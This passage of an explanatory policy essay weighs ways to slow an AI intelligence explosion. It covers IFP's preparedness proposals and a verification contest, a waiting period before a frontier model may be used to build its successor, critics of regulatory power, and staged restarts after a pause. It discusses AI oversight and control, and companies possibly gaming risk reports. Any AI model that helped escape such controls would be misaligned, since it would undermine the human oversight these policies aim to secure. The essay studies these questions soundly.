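The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, would write the guidelines. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year and to place its own staff inside the companies, which should make detection fast. But IFP isn't asking the government to commit to the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider a response. If they already had the necessary powers, this might take about five months, which is fast enough for an 18-month or five-year takeoff but not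 a six-month one. If Congress had to act first, it would take more than a year.

A fully automatic response would be faster, but a faulty measurement that no one had reviewed could disrupt a company. A government could instead make the first 60 days of a restriction automatic and use that time to decide whether to continue it. The decision would still take two months, but the dangerous research would stop in the meantime.

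IFP also offers 23 recommendations that it considers worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They are meant to target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. One is an early-warning system, costing about $80 million a year, that would monitor wastewater and travellers for new pathogens. It would be useful at any takeoff speed and in an ordinary pandemic. IFP adds that a society better able to withstand AI-driven disruptions could let AI advance further before pacing became necessary.

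Other recommendations concern verification, which barely 50 people worldwide work on, even by some optimistic counts. IFP warns that without better technology, pacing could amount to pausing, because governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres. It proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use small computing clusters, then win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before a real treaty depends on the technology, but it has to happen before takeoff.

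Two of the recommendations are less clearly safe at either speed. IFP would make data centres easier to build, which would make more compute available for an intelligence explosion. It would also tighten chip controls, whose overall effect Marsh finds unclear. IFP argues that both measures would give the government more time by extending the American lead, which it estimates policy could increase from about eight months to over two years in the best case. But a longer lead lowers the risk only if the leader uses it to slow down.

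### A wait before each new model helps with research

A rule that applies to every new frontier model doesn't require anyone to notice that takeoff has begun. This is the attraction of the law that Anthropic's chief executive proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier in general. The last would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

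The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a substantially more capable frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes the proposal at length. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

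Because the rule is already in force, the response takes almost no time. The wait is a shorter research-model lag, so it also has more effect when AI improves faster. A 60-day wait leaves researchers with a model about 7% less useful than the newest one if usefulness doubles every 18 months, and about 37% less useful if it doubles every three months.

The total delay is modest, however. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in a September essay that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s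 3 steps to pace AI development*. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

Four extra months would matter a great deal in a takeoff that would otherwise last six months, less in one that would last 18 months, and very little in one that would last five years. The length of the delay would also vary with the speed of takeoff, and Gould and Bostock's figure comes from a single forecast. The wait may have the same weakness as the lag in Gan's model, where delay late in takeoff can raise the risk if safety research achieves little.

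Someone also has to decide which models are "substantially" more capable. A company that improved its model a little every week might never produce one. An agency could address this by adding up all the gains since the last waiting period, but it would need a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text. This could help measure gains from the first stage of training, but it would miss improvements from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

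Anthropic's own rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides what qualifies. Embedded evaluators could check this, but only if they see enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone can write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its safety policy.

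One amendment would let many more people check. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would forbid a company to use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't control a model well enough for the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. The released version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, to keep rivals from using it for that during the wait.

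The amendment would reduce the secrecy that product rules leave in place, but it might also help China catch up, because it would give American companies a reason to release models sooner. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that later releases would preserve the American lead, or even widen it. It also argues that restricting American companies' compute or use of automated research would shrink the lead without eliminating it. If so, the United States could adopt a waiting period without an agreement with China, though probably not a slowdown of several years.

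### Too much power or too little action

Critics attack the plan from opposite directions. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could stop a model, and that costly rules would protect the companies that helped write them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Chinese state media made a similar accusation about the September essay, calling it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether.

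The objection about officials is strongest against the agency's power to extend the wait, since "considerably" could mean years. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons, allow appeals, and get a new vote in Congress for any wait beyond a certain length. These checks would take time, but that wouldn't make a fast takeoff more dangerous if the wait stayed in force in the meantime.

Representative Greg Casar says slowing down isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

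If Lifland is right, capacity-building and short waits may also give politicians a false sense that they have dealt with the problem. Amodei himself wrote in an earlier essay that measures that merely preserve options, such as transparency laws, "are not enough". Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being sufficient, but argue that people who want stricter rules should support it anyway because sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of passing soon. Both arguments are about political psychology, and neither side offers much evidence. A legislature could guard against complacency by specifying, in the law that funds the preparation, what would trigger stronger action and which official must take it.

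### How restrictions should end

A restriction that works at either speed also needs an ending that doesn't release an overhang all at once.

One safeguard is to end a pause when safety conditions are met instead of on a set date. In a scheme from *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant research, and other developers do the same. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. This prevents a pause from expiring while the danger remains, but it doesn't limit how fast developers move once they resume.

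After a 12-month pause in Gan's model, a developer has four times as much compute and can restart research at twice its old speed. With a staged restart, the regulator could instead limit the developer to its old amount of research compute at first and let that limit double every four months. The developer's total compute would keep doubling every six months, so the limit would take 24 months to catch up with it. If the limit doubled every three months, it would take 12 months.

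In a five-year takeoff, either schedule could end years before the takeoff did. In a six-month takeoff, the limit would probably still apply when AI reached top-expert level, so a staged restart would amount to a lasting speed limit. Officials could choose a schedule without knowing the speed of takeoff, but a very capable model could still make rapid progress within the limit through better algorithms.

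Limits on idle compute make the restart less abrupt. If the stock of compute doubled every 12 months during the pause instead of every six, research would resume at 1.4 times its old speed rather than twice. A government could allow new chips only in data centres with Marsh's inference-only equipment, so that the chips would serve customers instead of sitting idle. It could then lift the restriction one site at a time. This would slow a sudden collapse of the restriction only if the equipment were hard to remove, since companies could otherwise strip it out within days.

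Expiry dates are harder to design. They protect well against the abuse of standby powers, because a government can't extend a restriction without a new vote, but they also create the sudden ending that a staged restart is meant to prevent. A legislature could keep the protection and avoid the sudden ending if a failed renewal vote automatically started the staged restart instead of removing every limit that day. A court ruling or a later repeal could still end the restriction at once, which is a reason to limit the chips physically as well as legally.

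Foreign competition may force a pause to end before any safety threshold is met. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The pace of the restart would depend on China's progress, so American officials would need a current estimate of it. A four-month-old estimate might be good enough in a five-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff it could leave out most of what had happened.
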